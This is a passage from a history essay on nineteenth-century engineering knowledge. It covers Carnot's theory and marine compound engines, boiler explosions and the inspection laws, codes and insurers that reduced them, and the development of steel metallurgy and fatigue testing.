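Few engineers used Carnot's book either. He had paid for 600 copies himself. In 1834 Émile Clapeyron, another French engineer, restated the argument in calculus and drew the cycle as a loop like Southern's, but neither he nor his colleagues seem to have applied it to building engines. When Thomson looked for the book in Paris in 1845, the booksellers had not heard of Carnot.

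Thomson was slow to give up the caloric theory. In 1848 he showed that Carnot's theory could supply an absolute scale of temperature, but in the same paper he called the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible". James Joule's experiments were already providing evidence against this view. A year later Thomson compared working engines with Carnot's limit. He calculated that a perfect engine with steam at 140°C and a condenser at 30°C would yield 440 foot-pounds of work from the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree. The modern formula gives about 370. Thomson's figure was nearly a fifth too high because he assumed that all the heat reached the condenser, with none of it converted into work.

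### The theory goes to sea

William Rankine, who later calculated safe wind pressures for *Captain*, was professor of civil engineering at Glasgow and did the most to bring the theory to engineers. In a talk in Liverpool in 1854, he stated the limit as a rule of proportion that anyone could calculate. His *Manual of the Steam Engine and Other Prime Movers*, published in 1859, contained about 500 pages of mathematics and practical applications.

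According to Technics History, John Elder, a marine engine builder in the same city, belonged to Rankine's circle and probably took his advice on steam jackets before the book came out. In January 1853 Elder and his partner patented a double-cylinder, or compound, engine for ships. Woolf had used the same arrangement, but now there was a clear reason for it. In a single cylinder, the metal meets hot steam and then cool steam on every stroke, which is a milder form of Newcomen's problem. Two cylinders share the drop in temperature, so each stays closer to the temperature of its own steam.

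Elder also had a patient customer in the Pacific Steam Navigation Company, which ran ships along the west coast of South America. Its good coal came from Britain on sailing ships, a round trip of 19,000 miles. Satisfying the company took four years from the patent. Its ship *Valparaiso* then burned 25 per cent less coal than a comparable ship with single-cylinder engines.

In 1866 Alfred Holt of Liverpool launched the *Agamemnon* for the China tea trade, where steamships burning the usual five pounds of coal per horsepower-hour could not compete with sail. He also persuaded the Board of Trade that higher steam pressures were safe at sea. By about 1890 ships had triple-expansion engines, which used steam at about 160 pounds per square inch, expanded it in three stages, and burned a pound and a half of coal per horsepower-hour.

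Carnot, Thomson and Rankine drew at least one wrong conclusion from their theory. They all saw great promise in hot-air engines, because air can be very hot without reaching a dangerous pressure. Rankine mentioned one that had run at 650°F (343°C). With a 40°C condenser, the theoretical limit on efficiency at that temperature is 49 per cent, and on paper no steam engine of the day came near it. In practice, hot-air engines never got beyond small domestic jobs. Engineers could calculate the maximum efficiency from the theory, but not how close a particular machine would get to it.

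### How much of the gain came first

All these engines can be compared by the share of their coal's heat that they turned into work. Carnot put the heat in a kilogram of carbon at 7,000 kilocalories. If all coal gave that much heat, an engine burning one pound per horsepower-hour would turn about 20 per cent of it into work, one burning two pounds would turn 10 per cent, and so on. The Cornish figures below are based on performances recorded in Carnot and Thomson's volume, Smeaton's on Baracca, and those for Watt and triple expansion on Technics History. The ordinary Newcomen figure is based on the assumption that Watt's engine saved 75 per cent. The limits are all calculated for a condenser at 40°C.

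| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Efficiency | Carnot's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Newcomen | about 30 lb | 0.7% | 17% |
| Newcomen, improved by Smeaton, 1772 | about 20 lb | 1% | 17% |
| Watt | about 7.5 lb | 3% | 18% |
| Good Cornish engine, average, 1840s | 3.4 lb | 6% | 24% |
| Best Cornish engine in regular work, 1840 | 1.9 lb | 11% | 24% |
| Triple expansion, about 1890 | 1.5 lb | 13% | 32% |

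These efficiencies count the heat lost up the chimney, whereas Carnot's limit applies only to heat that reaches the steam, so the engines themselves were somewhat more efficient than these figures suggest. The coals also differed in quality. Still, coal consumption fell about twentyfold between Newcomen and triple expansion. By 1840, before Clausius and Thomson had published a correct theory, the best Cornish engine had already cut it sixteenfold, and the average good one about ninefold. Thomson also mentions a trial at the Fowey Consols mine, reported in 1845, which works out at a pound and a half of coal per horsepower-hour. If the report is accurate (Thomson calls the Cornish performances "alleged"), a Cornish pumping engine matched the coal consumption of the best ships of 1890 some 45 years earlier.

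The evidence that theory helped is stronger for ocean steamships. Their coal use fell from five pounds per horsepower-hour to one and a half in about three decades, and the Cornish engineers had not shown how to do this in a ship. The triple-expansion engine and the best Cornish engine of 1840 each reached a little over 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency possible at their operating temperatures. Nearly all of the later engine's advantage came from hotter steam, as Carnot had recommended. It is unclear how much credit he deserves, since Trevithick and Woolf had been raising steam pressures, and therefore temperatures, before he wrote.

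### What the engine owed to science

A well-known saying holds that science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine* traces it to the American biochemist Lawrence Henderson, perhaps in 1917, but finds no original source. The saying is accurate for thermodynamics, since Carnot began with engines and Clapeyron's diagram had the same form as the one Southern's pencil drew.

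Ferguson thinks the saying fits Newcomen especially badly. He agrees that nobody clearly understood heat in the engine until about 1860, but he calls seventeenth-century work on air pressure an "indispensable prerequisite". Evangelista Torricelli and Blaise Pascal had established that air presses on everything beneath it. Otto von Guericke and Christiaan Huygens looked for ways to make that pressure do work, and in 1690 Denis Papin published a design in which steam condensed beneath a piston in a cylinder. Papin cooled the cylinder from the outside. Newcomen sprayed a jet of water inside it, which raised the speed from three or four strokes a minute to 12 or 14.

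"Indispensable" may be too strong. In 1615, almost thirty years before Torricelli's experiment, the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a solar fountain whose copper vessels drew water up from a cistern as they cooled at night. He thought the water rose because nature abhors a vacuum, so a person could evidently use air pressure while misunderstanding it. It is also unclear what Newcomen had read. Crawford repeats a story that the physicist Robert Hooke advised him in 1703 to drive the piston by vacuum alone, but Hooke died in March of that year. Ferguson found no surviving record of where Newcomen got his ideas.

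Newcomen could estimate the pull of his piston. His rule, recorded by the popular science lecturer John Desaguliers in 1734, five years after Newcomen's death, was to square the diameter in inches, multiply by ten to get pounds, and subtract between a quarter and a third for friction and other losses. For the 21-inch piston this gives roughly 2,900 to 3,300 pounds, not far above the ton and a quarter that Ferguson estimates it lifted. This craftsman's rule works because air pressure is nearly constant.

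Historians have argued about how much Watt owed to Black. Watt noticed the effect of latent heat himself, and Black explained it. Either way, Watt had measurements of heat when he designed the condenser, so the engine was no longer pure craft by 1769.

The start date depends on whether the theory had to predict force or fuel use. For the force of the stroke there was no wait, because the science of air pressure was in print before Newcomen's engine of 1712. Counting from 1712 makes sense only for fuel use, which Newcomen had no way to calculate. Even for fuel, the count should arguably start with Watt, because he was selling fuel economy. Boulton & Watt charged the Wheal Busy mine £700 a year out of the about £2,400 that its engine saved.

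| Event | Year | Years after Newcomen | Years after Watt's patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine | 1712 | 0 | |
| Watt's patent | 1769 | 57 | 0 |
| Carnot's book | 1824 | 112 | 55 |
| Clapeyron's paper | 1834 | 122 | 65 |
| Clausius and Thomson | 1850–51 | 138–139 | 81–82 |
| Elder's engine satisfies its buyer | about 1857 | 145 | 88 |
| Rankine's manual | 1859 | 147 | 90 |
| Holt's *Agamemnon* | 1866 | 154 | 97 |

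First use therefore dates to 1712. A sound explanation came in 1824 if Carnot's limit on efficiency is enough, or in 1850 if it must also be right about heat. Usable prediction came with Rankine's manual in 1859, which makes the transition time 147 years, or 84 if counted from 1775, when Watt's first successful full-sized engine was ready. Routine use is harder to date, but it probably came between Rankine's manual and the triple-expansion ships of about 1890.

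Of these dates, 1859 has the weakest support. Rankine's manual is good evidence that an engineer could calculate an engine's fuel economy from published theory, but it is not good evidence that anyone outside his circle had done so before building an engine.

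## Boiler explosions and what reduced them

An engineer could use Rankine's manual to calculate how much coal an engine should burn, but not whether its boiler would burst. That danger was small while Watt's patent lasted. Watt refused to build high-pressure engines because he expected them to explode, and boilers then rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch (psi). After the patent expired in 1800, Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines in which steam pushed the piston directly, and pressures soon passed 30 psi.

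Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports 2 explosions and 3 deaths in Britain in the first decade of the century, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. Early records are poor, and there were far more boilers by the 1860s, but from about 1840 deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of the country's stationary engines.

### Why boilers burst

The most notorious boilers were on the steamboats of the Mississippi and Ohio. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical one as a cylinder 42 inches across and about 32 feet long, made of riveted quarter-inch wrought-iron plates. Two flues ran through it to carry hot gas past the water.

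The pull on the iron is easy to calculate. Imagine slicing the boiler lengthwise into two half-cylinders. For each inch of length, the steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. Two strips of wall, each as wide as the plate is thick, hold them together. Dividing the force by the area of iron gives the hoop stress:

hoop stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness, or pr/t

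From 1852, American law limited passenger steamboats to a working pressure of 110 psi. At that pressure, the river boiler's hoop stress is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 psi. Inspectors also had to fill the boiler with water once a year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. For a boiler working at the legal limit, the test pressure was 165 psi, which gives a hoop stress of 13,860 psi. The stress along the boiler's length is only half the hoop stress, so a lengthwise seam is much more likely to open than one running around the shell.

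A sound boiler could withstand this. In a letter published in Scientific American's *Cause of Boiler Explosions* in 1860, federal steamboat inspector Benjamin Crawford estimated that a 40-inch boiler of quarter-inch iron with sound ends should hold 300 psi. That pressure would produce a hoop stress of 24,000 psi, about two and a half times the stress in the river boiler at the legal limit.

Corrosion thinned boiler plates until they had no safety margin left. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, a collection by Marten, the chief engineer of an inspection and insurance company in the English Midlands, describes a case at Sheffield in 1865. A piece of plate blew out of a boiler after leaking seams and damp brickwork had thinned it to an eighth of an inch in about 18 months. The same thinning would double the stress on the river boiler.

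Low water in the boiler was a particular problem on riverboats. Iron with water behind it stays fairly cool even over a fire, but once the water drops below it, the metal can get red-hot and soften. The feed pump, which topped up the boiler, ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept their fires going at landings to save time, so the boilers kept losing water that the pump couldn't replace. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. A separately driven pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", solved the problem and became widespread in the years before 1852.

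Some boilers were dangerous from the start. The cast-iron boiler that burst in London in 1815, prompting Parliament's first inquiry, had one side too thin to bear the pressure. In boilers with internal flues, the flue could also collapse. Steam stretches the outer shell but squeezes the flue, and a long, wide flue buckles well before the iron reaches its breaking stress. The hoop formula doesn't predict this because it leaves out the flue's length. Careful experiments led engineers to put strengthening rings around the flues, yet Marten knew of works where one boiler after another collapsed and the owners still thought rings unnecessary.

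By 1866 he had collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. In 397 of them, he thought the cause was too uncertain to classify. The table compares the other 649 with his count of British explosions over the next four years.

| Cause | Up to 1866 | 1866–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Worn, corroded or burnt plates | 145 | 89 |
| Excess pressure | 137 | 25 |
| Faulty construction, fittings or repair | 125 | 69 |
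| Collapsed internal tubes | 119 | no separate count |
| Low water, scale or badly placed flues | 114 | 28 |
| Outside causes (or, in the later count, uncertain) | 9 | 8 |

Marten's company sold inspections, so he had some incentive to find faults that an inspector could catch. Still, the variety of causes explains why no single device could have made boilers safe.

### Valves and plugs

A safety valve is a weighted lid that lifts when the pressure gets too high. Adding weight to the lid let the pressure rise further, which got more work from the same engine, and Bartrip reports that operators commonly put bricks on their valves. A factory inspector doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. The inspector also knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Some builders mounted the valve on the steam pipe, so shutting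 off steam to the engine also cut the valve off from the boiler. Even a working valve couldn't prevent an explosion when corroded iron gave way at the ordinary working pressure.

The second device was a fusible plug, a piece of lead or soft alloy that melted if the boiler overheated. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, discussed both devices in a 1992 paper, reprinted in 2021 in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*. She writes that explosions continued because engineers did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler and because they had assumed that owners and operators would be careful and competent. The second reason better explains why safety valves did not stop the explosions, since people who put bricks on them were disabling devices that worked.

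### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed as many as 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he agreed to pay for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, at an estimated cost of about $1,500. Historians usually count this funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

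Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work from 1831 to 1836. His team built a small glass boiler with brass ends and a larger iron one, both with instruments for comparing the true water level with the level on the gauge. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, describes how they used the boilers to test the explanations for explosions that people gave at the time.

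One theory held that water thrown onto overheated metal flashed into steam so fast that the boiler burst. When the team injected water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further when they added more water. Another theory held that steam broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The experiments showed no such decomposition. Steamboat men also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. In a quarry outside the city, the team gradually raised the pressure in a test boiler until it exploded just as violently.

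Boiler explosions are violent because the water in a working boiler is far above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. When a seam opens, the pressure drops and part of the water turns to steam at once, tearing the hole wider. Marten equated the effect of each cubic foot of water at 60 psi with that of a pound of gunpowder.

Fusible alloys did badly too. Steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which changed the melting point of the rest. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube, where heat would reach it but pressure would not. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures on a machine he had designed for the purpose.

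The institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837, but few people on the rivers saw the results. Apart from serialization in the institute's journal, only 500 copies of the explosion report were printed. In 1849, the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in a report that had a print run of 10,000.

Even then, the information did not always reach the people running the boilers. The steamboat *Knoxville* blew up at New Orleans in December 1850. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, quotes a captain from a nearby boat who recalled that a boy had tried to sell the *Knoxville*'s engineer a pamphlet on explosions that day, and that the engineer had said he understood his business and had no use for such books. In 1866 an English jury still blamed an explosion at Leicester on the decomposition of steam. Marten thought the real cause was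 a manhole that had weakened the shell.

The institute's research also led Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, to develop a safety guard that used fusible alloy to warn of overheating. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats, but Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well. The boats' engineers called it "humbug" and resented having a machine replace their judgment, and their revolt ended its use by the early 1860s.

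### Two laws and a falling death rate

Congress ignored the institute's proposals for regulation until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) puts the death toll at 81, while Langlois and colleagues put it at 151. White argues that fear of sudden, random death produced the steamboat laws, not any change in American ideas about government.

The law Congress passed that summer required two inspections a year but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 a visit that boat owners paid them, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The 1852 law created a federal inspection service at public expense. It introduced the annual pressure test and the 110 psi limit, and required licensed engineers, iron stamped with its quality, an adequate supply of feed water and a safety valve in a locked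 case.

In a 1966 article, the historian John Burke described these laws as the response to an unregulated system that had failed. Nobody knows exactly how many people died. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people from 1816 to 1848, and the historian Louis Hunter later estimated 3,270.

Langlois and colleagues thought Burke had left out the growth in traffic. They combined new counts of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled. Multiplying their yearly rates by their mileages gives these totals:

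| | 1825–29 | 1840–44 | 1848–52 | 1856–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-miles (millions) | 449 | 4,129 | 8,493 | 13,706 |
| Explosions | 17 | 41 | 69 | 25 |
| Deaths | 88 | 292 | 899 | 402 |
| Deaths per million person-miles (average of yearly rates) | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Deaths per million person-miles fell about eightfold between the first five years and the last, and much of the fall came before 1852. But boilers were killing ten times as many people in 1850 as in the 1820s, and a newspaper reader at the time would have noticed only that increase. Both accounts are therefore partly right. Langlois and colleagues overstate the improvement, though, when they say the system was steadily getting safer from the beginning. The death rate rose by nearly half between the early 1840s and the years just before the second law, because the average explosion killed more people.

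They then estimated the laws' effects, allowing for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They found no detectable effect of the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per person-mile were about 65 per cent below the trend. (The coefficient is −1.049 on a logarithmic scale, and e to the power −1.049 is 0.35.) When they moved the date of the law back to 1850 or 1848, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so the change does seem to have happened in the early 1850s.

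This is fairly good evidence that the law reduced explosions, but it comes from a first draft with 36 yearly observations, only eight of them after the change. Doctor pumps, better water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends had all spread shortly before 1852, and the 10,000 copies of the Patent Office report had gone out in 1849. The draft also projects the pre-1852 pattern forward. Explosions were 77 per cent below that projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860, which suggests that ordinary improvement would have achieved some of the gain a few years later anyway.

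Langlois and colleagues end by suggesting that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. They can't show this from their figures, because their model doesn't measure the spread of research.

The data also end before the worst explosion, in April 1865, when three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. The 1852 law was in force at the time. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the dead at more than 1,500, nearly four times the number killed in all the explosions of 1856–60.

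### Tests, inspectors and insurers

Crawford's district, which included Pittsburgh, Wheeling and Cincinnati, shows the 1852 law at its best. In the year to September 1860, he and his colleagues inspected 205 steamboats, none of which exploded. They found 11 defective boilers and revoked or refused 30 engineers' and pilots' licences, mostly for drinking.

Yet Crawford still believed a version of the flash-steam theory. In the same letter, he explained a recent explosion in Pittsburgh by calculating that 66 square feet of overheated iron could turn about 15 gallons of water into steam. The Franklin Institute had published its contrary result 24 years earlier. His mistake did little harm on the steamboats, because a boiler that leaks under test pressure needs repair whatever the inspector believes about the cause of explosions.

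Marten pointed out that dangerously corroded old boilers had passed the test at double their working pressure. The hoop formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the river boiler's iron gives way at Crawford's 24,000 psi and corrosion thins it evenly. The boiler will pass the test at 165 psi as long as at least 0.144 inches of iron remain, and it will burst at its working pressure of 110 psi when 0.096 inches remain. The difference is about a twentieth of an inch, so a boiler that loses a twelfth of an inch a year could pass its annual test and burst seven months later.

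Marten therefore wanted someone to examine every part of a boiler frequently, inside and out. He judged that this would have caught nearly all the faults behind the 219 British explosions of 1866–70. Such inspections required boilers and flues large enough for a man to enter, which many builders had not provided.

In Britain, private bodies did most of this work on land. The engineer William Fairbairn and other Manchester steam users founded an inspection association in 1855, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. It refused to offer insurance, arguing that cover would make owners careless. But owners wanted insurance, and competition from commercial insurers, which began in 1859, forced the association to offer its own financial guarantee in 1864. Many owners took out a small policy, perhaps for £100, mainly to get the cheap inspection included with it. Because the insurer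 had so little at stake, it sometimes didn't inspect.

A parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, saying it would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. The chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* (Irish Statute Book) required owners to report every explosion to the Board of Trade within 24 hours.

Federal inspectors checked boilers on American steamboats but not on land. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* criticized this in 1869, saying that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, brought the British model to the United States. It counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths for 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*,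 written about 1916, Fitch reports that insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. He warned that economizing on inspection could raise losses out of proportion to the saving.

By Leveson's figures, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905. The United States had about twice as many people, so its death rate per head was more than ten times Britain's, though a fair comparison would also need the number of boilers in each country. Leveson credits Britain's enforcement of high standards, and Bartrip's history suggests that private inspectors and insurers did much of the enforcing for decades. Fitch blamed the American figure on a national spirit of "hustle" and on very rapid industrial growth. A difference in scientific knowledge can't explain the gap, because engineers in both countries could read the same books.

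### The boiler code

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state then adopted a short set of rules that limited the pressure in cast-iron boilers to 25 psi and covered details such as rivets and plugs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code, a 114-page book dated 1914 and published in 1915. Some boiler makers objected to the pressure limits. John Parker, a Philadelphia boiler maker, accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

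A code guides the design of a boiler, whereas an inspector can condemn weak seams or flues too narrow to enter only after somebody has built the boiler and paid for it. It is harder to establish how many lives this code saved, since inspection, insurance and workers' compensation laws were all expanding in the same years. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in locomotive explosions a few years after federal rules on the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers, but he relied on only the latest year or two of figures, and they were for a different kind of boiler.

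### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson studied the history of boilers because she thought software engineers were repeating it. Boiler design had lagged behind engine design, and in her view methods for writing reliable software similarly lagged behind computer hardware. She compared two systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. A Canadian one used about 6,000 lines of simple code, which engineers could check by formal methods. A British one, then awaiting its licence, had 100,000 lines, too many for such checks.

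She compares the fusible plug to a technique in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. People trusted both safety devices without testing the assumptions behind them. Engineers had borrowed majority voting from hardware, where identical parts wear out at random. It works for software only if different teams make different mistakes, and a series of experiments had cast doubt on that.

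She also argued that safe high-pressure engines needed a deeper scientific foundation than low-pressure ones. The record supports her on design, since builders had to learn about buckling flues and the strength of hot iron. It is less clear for operation, where men like Crawford prevented explosions with a water pump even though their theory was mistaken. Software engineers can't easily copy Crawford because a programming error, unlike corrosion, may leave nothing for an inspector to find and measure until a particular combination of inputs triggers it.

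### Dating the change

High-pressure boilers came into use just after 1800. The Franklin Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 are the best candidates for a sound explanation of why they exploded. By 1860 steamboat inspectors were setting each boiler's permitted pressure from its diameter, the thickness of its iron and its test result, so usable prediction arrived between 1852 and 1860, 52 to 60 years after the first use. Prediction became routine on passenger steamboats with the 1852 law, but across American industry only with the code of 1914–15, about 115 years after the first use.

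These dates apply to the strength of a boiler in known condition. Nobody in 1915 could calculate when a particular old boiler would fail, so insurers still had to send inspectors. That year the inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous.

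## Metals: from the smith's rules to materials science

To predict when a cracked boiler will burst, a designer has to calculate how fast the crack grows and how long it can get before the iron breaks. Designers who work in metal also need to know how hard and strong a piece of steel will be after a given treatment, which depends on the steel's internal structure. Different people solved these two problems, decades apart, so each needs its own set of dates.

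### Why quenched steel is hard

A smith who makes a chisel heats the steel until it glows cherry red and plunges it into water. The steel comes out very hard, but so brittle that a hammer blow may shatter it. He then polishes it and warms it gently, watching a film of oxide colour the surface. If he stops at pale straw, at roughly 220°C, the edge stays hard. If he goes on to blue, at about 300°C, the steel becomes softer and tougher, which suits a spring. He doesn't need to know what happens inside the metal, but his rules hold only for the kind of steel he learned on, and wrought iron treated the same way hardly hardens.

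Smiths had worked like this since antiquity, but it makes sense to start the count at about 1860, when the Bessemer process began to produce steel by the ton. *The past, present, and future of fracture mechanics* (Cotterell, 2002) dates the trouble with brittle steel in large structures from that decade.

Henry Clifton Sorby, a Sheffield geologist, had been studying rocks under the microscope before he turned to metals in 1863. The encyclopaedia entry *Sorby, Henry Clifton* says he was prompted by two evenings at a local society on ornamental etching and the manufacture of iron and steel. Sorby ground pieces of steel flat, polished them and etched them with dilute nitric acid, which eats into some constituents faster than others. He saw under the microscope that the steel consisted of distinct crystalline substances.

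*The metallurgical work of Henry Clifton Sorby and an annotated catalogue* (Edyvean and Hammond, 1997) shows that Sorby did almost all this work between the summer of 1863 and early 1865, then stopped, and did not publish it properly for another twenty years. Lighting was part of the problem, because a strong lens sits so close to an opaque specimen that it blocks the light. By January 1866 the London firm that had made Sorby's microscope had an attachment that sent light down through the lens, but its users looked at beetle scales and insect hairs. Rice's *Micro-Structural Characteristics of Steel*, an early American survey, describes Sorby as alone in the field for nearly twenty years.

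In the autumn of 1885 Sorby finally examined his old specimens under the new light, at magnifications of up to 650. One constituent, which metallurgists now call pearlite, was a stack of alternating layers, each less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He guessed that iron and carbon form a single substance at high temperature, and that this substance splits on cooling into layers of soft iron and a hard compound containing all the carbon. In 1886 he suggested that quenching may keep the hot substance from splitting.

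That is close to the modern explanation. It also implied that any ingredient that hinders the split should make a steel easier to harden. Sorby thought tungsten had this effect in Mushet's "self-hardening" steel, but he could not supply a temperature or a cooling rate. Edyvean and Hammond believe that physical metallurgy would have advanced much sooner if he had made and published these observations twenty years earlier. They are probably right, since the specimens and the illuminator both existed by 1866.

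### Temperatures, atoms and obstacles

Around 1900, William Roberts-Austen in London and Hendrik Roozeboom in the Netherlands drew the iron–carbon phase diagram. It plots temperature against carbon content, and its lines mark where one constituent turns into another. Above the upper lines, all the carbon dissolves in the iron, forming austenite, Sorby's hot substance. When austenite cools slowly below 727°C, it splits into ferrite, which is nearly pure iron, and cementite, a carbide.

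A metallurgist could now read off how hot to make the steel before quenching. With 0.4 per cent carbon it has to reach about 800°C to become austenite throughout, and with 0.77 per cent only 727°C. A quench from below 727°C won't harden either of them. She could also calculate what slow cooling would produce. Ferrite holds about 0.02 per cent carbon and pearlite about 0.77, so for the 0.4 per cent steel:

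share of pearlite = (0.4 − 0.02) ÷ (0.77 − 0.02) ≈ 0.51

About half the metal should be pearlite and the rest ferrite, and she could check this under a microscope.

The diagram only describes steel that cools slowly enough to reach equilibrium, so it doesn't include martensite, the hard constituent of quenched steel. To work out how fast to quench, a metallurgist had to know how long austenite survives at each temperature before it breaks down. Edmund Davenport and Edgar Bain of United States Steel measured this in 1930. Their curves showed why a thick bar quenched in water stays soft in the middle. The surface cools before the austenite there can break down, but the centre loses heat too slowly. In 1942 Marcus Grossmann published a method for calculating how thick a bar could be and still harden to its centre, given the steel's composition and grain size.

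Meanwhile physicists had found a way to measure the arrangement of the atoms. In 1912 Max von Laue and two colleagues in Munich showed that a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots. Lawrence Bragg soon gave the rule that turns the pattern into distances:

wavelength = 2 × spacing of the atomic layers × sine of the angle

X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) reflect from iron at about 22 degrees, which gives a spacing of 0.20 nanometres between layers of atoms. In the 1920s such measurements confirmed Sorby's guess about quenching. In martensite, carbon atoms are trapped between the iron atoms and push them apart. At 0.8 per cent carbon, the crystal is almost 4 per cent longer in one direction than in the others, and the stretch grows with the carbon content.

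This still did not explain why a stretched crystal should be hard, or the more basic puzzle of why real crystals are so weak. Sliding one whole layer of atoms over the next in a perfect iron crystal takes a stress of roughly 13,000 megapascals (MPa), but real crystals of pure iron give way at a stress hundreds of times smaller. In 1934 Geoffrey Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi independently explained the difference by proposing that crystals contain dislocations, which are lines where an extra half-layer of atoms ends. A dislocation can move through the crystal one row of atoms at a time, much as a ruck moves across a carpet.

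Metal is soft where dislocations move freely and hard where something blocks them. Trapped carbon blocks them in martensite. When a smith warms the chisel, some of the carbon comes out as tiny carbide particles, and these are obstacles too. Orowan gave a formula for such particles in 1948:

stress needed to push a dislocation past ≈ shear stiffness × size of one atomic step ÷ distance between particles

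For iron, the stiffness is about 80,000 MPa and the step is 0.25 nanometres, so particles 100 nanometres apart add about 200 MPa of strength. If further heating leaves fewer, larger particles 200 nanometres apart, they add only about 100 MPa. The smith uses the straw and blue colours to judge temperature, which controls how much the metal softens.

Dislocation theory was better at explaining such trends than at predicting the hardness of a particular commercial steel, which steelmakers continued to measure. It could also mislead. Schütz (1996), in *A History of Fatigue*, notes that Orowan applied it to repeated loading in 1939 and pictured a crack forming in separate jumps. Electron microscopes later showed that the process was continuous. But the theory gave metallurgists a common language with people who studied ceramics and plastics. In the later 1950s, Northwestern University set up what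 is usually considered the first department of materials science, where students learned to predict the properties of any solid from its structure.

### Axles that broke without warning

On 8 May 1842 a crowded train was returning to Paris from Versailles when the axle of the leading locomotive broke. The carriages piled into the engine and caught fire, and the railway had locked the passengers in. Schütz puts the death toll at 60, and other estimates range from 52 to 200.

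Axles like this one broke after months or years of use, at stresses well below what the iron withstood in ordinary tests. Because the broken ends looked granular, many engineers thought vibration had turned tough, fibrous iron crystalline. William Rankine argued in the early 1840s that a crack spread inwards from the surface. James (2014) writes that fatigue got its name from the idea that metal grew "tired", and that microscopes had completely discredited the crystal theory by 1903. One Sheffield newspaper had hoped in 1863 that Sorby's research would settle the question, and if anyone had followed that research up, it could have discredited the theory forty years sooner.

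Vehicle operators had found rules that worked anyway. A French book of 1853, described by Schütz, reports that one mail-coach service replaced its axles after 60,000 kilometres, and that another inspected them thoroughly after 70,000 and welded the cracks. Many railway axles still broke. A member of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers told of a collection of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of failed ones.

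August Wöhler, who was in charge of rolling stock on a Prussian railway, began by measuring the loads on axles in service. In the late 1850s he fitted wagons with a scriber that scratched the axle's greatest deflection on a zinc plate, and ran them for 22,000 kilometres. He then bent an axle with a dynamometer to find the force that produced the same deflection. The worst load was 1.33 times the load at rest. An axle met this load less than once a mile, and its bearings wore out after about 200,000 miles, so Wöhler reasoned that an axle was safe if it could survive 200,000 bends of that size.

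From 1860 he published test results from a machine that rotated an axle under a bending load, so each turn stretched and squeezed the metal once. In his final report, in 1870, he concluded that repeating a stress many times can break a metal that would easily bear it once, and that the difference between the highest and lowest stress matters most. He recommended a safety factor of two on ordinary strength and another factor of two for fatigue. He gave no factor for riveted joints and sharp notches because he thought each needed its own tests.

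Wöhler put his results in tables. His successor plotted them as curves of stress against the number of cycles to failure, and in 1910 the American engineer Olin Basquin fitted a formula, largely to Wöhler's old figures:

stress = C × (number of cycles)ⁿ

C and n come from tests, and n is negative, around −0.1 for many steels. At that value, lowering the stress by a tenth multiplies the life by (1 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰, or nearly three.

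The stress–life curve gives usable predictions without explaining them, like the propeller tables that Durand and Lesley measured at Stanford. Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, call the understanding that came out of the early accidents phenomenological, meaning that it described what happened but not why. A designer could use the curve for a part with a shape and finish that somebody had tested, but not for a part that already had a crack in it.

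Even so, few designers used all of Wöhler's work. Schütz knows of no one besides Wöhler who designed a part for a limited life until about 75 years later. He also writes that English newspapers were still reporting the "most serious railway accident of the week" in 1887, and that fatigue caused many of those accidents.

### Griffith and the scratched shaft

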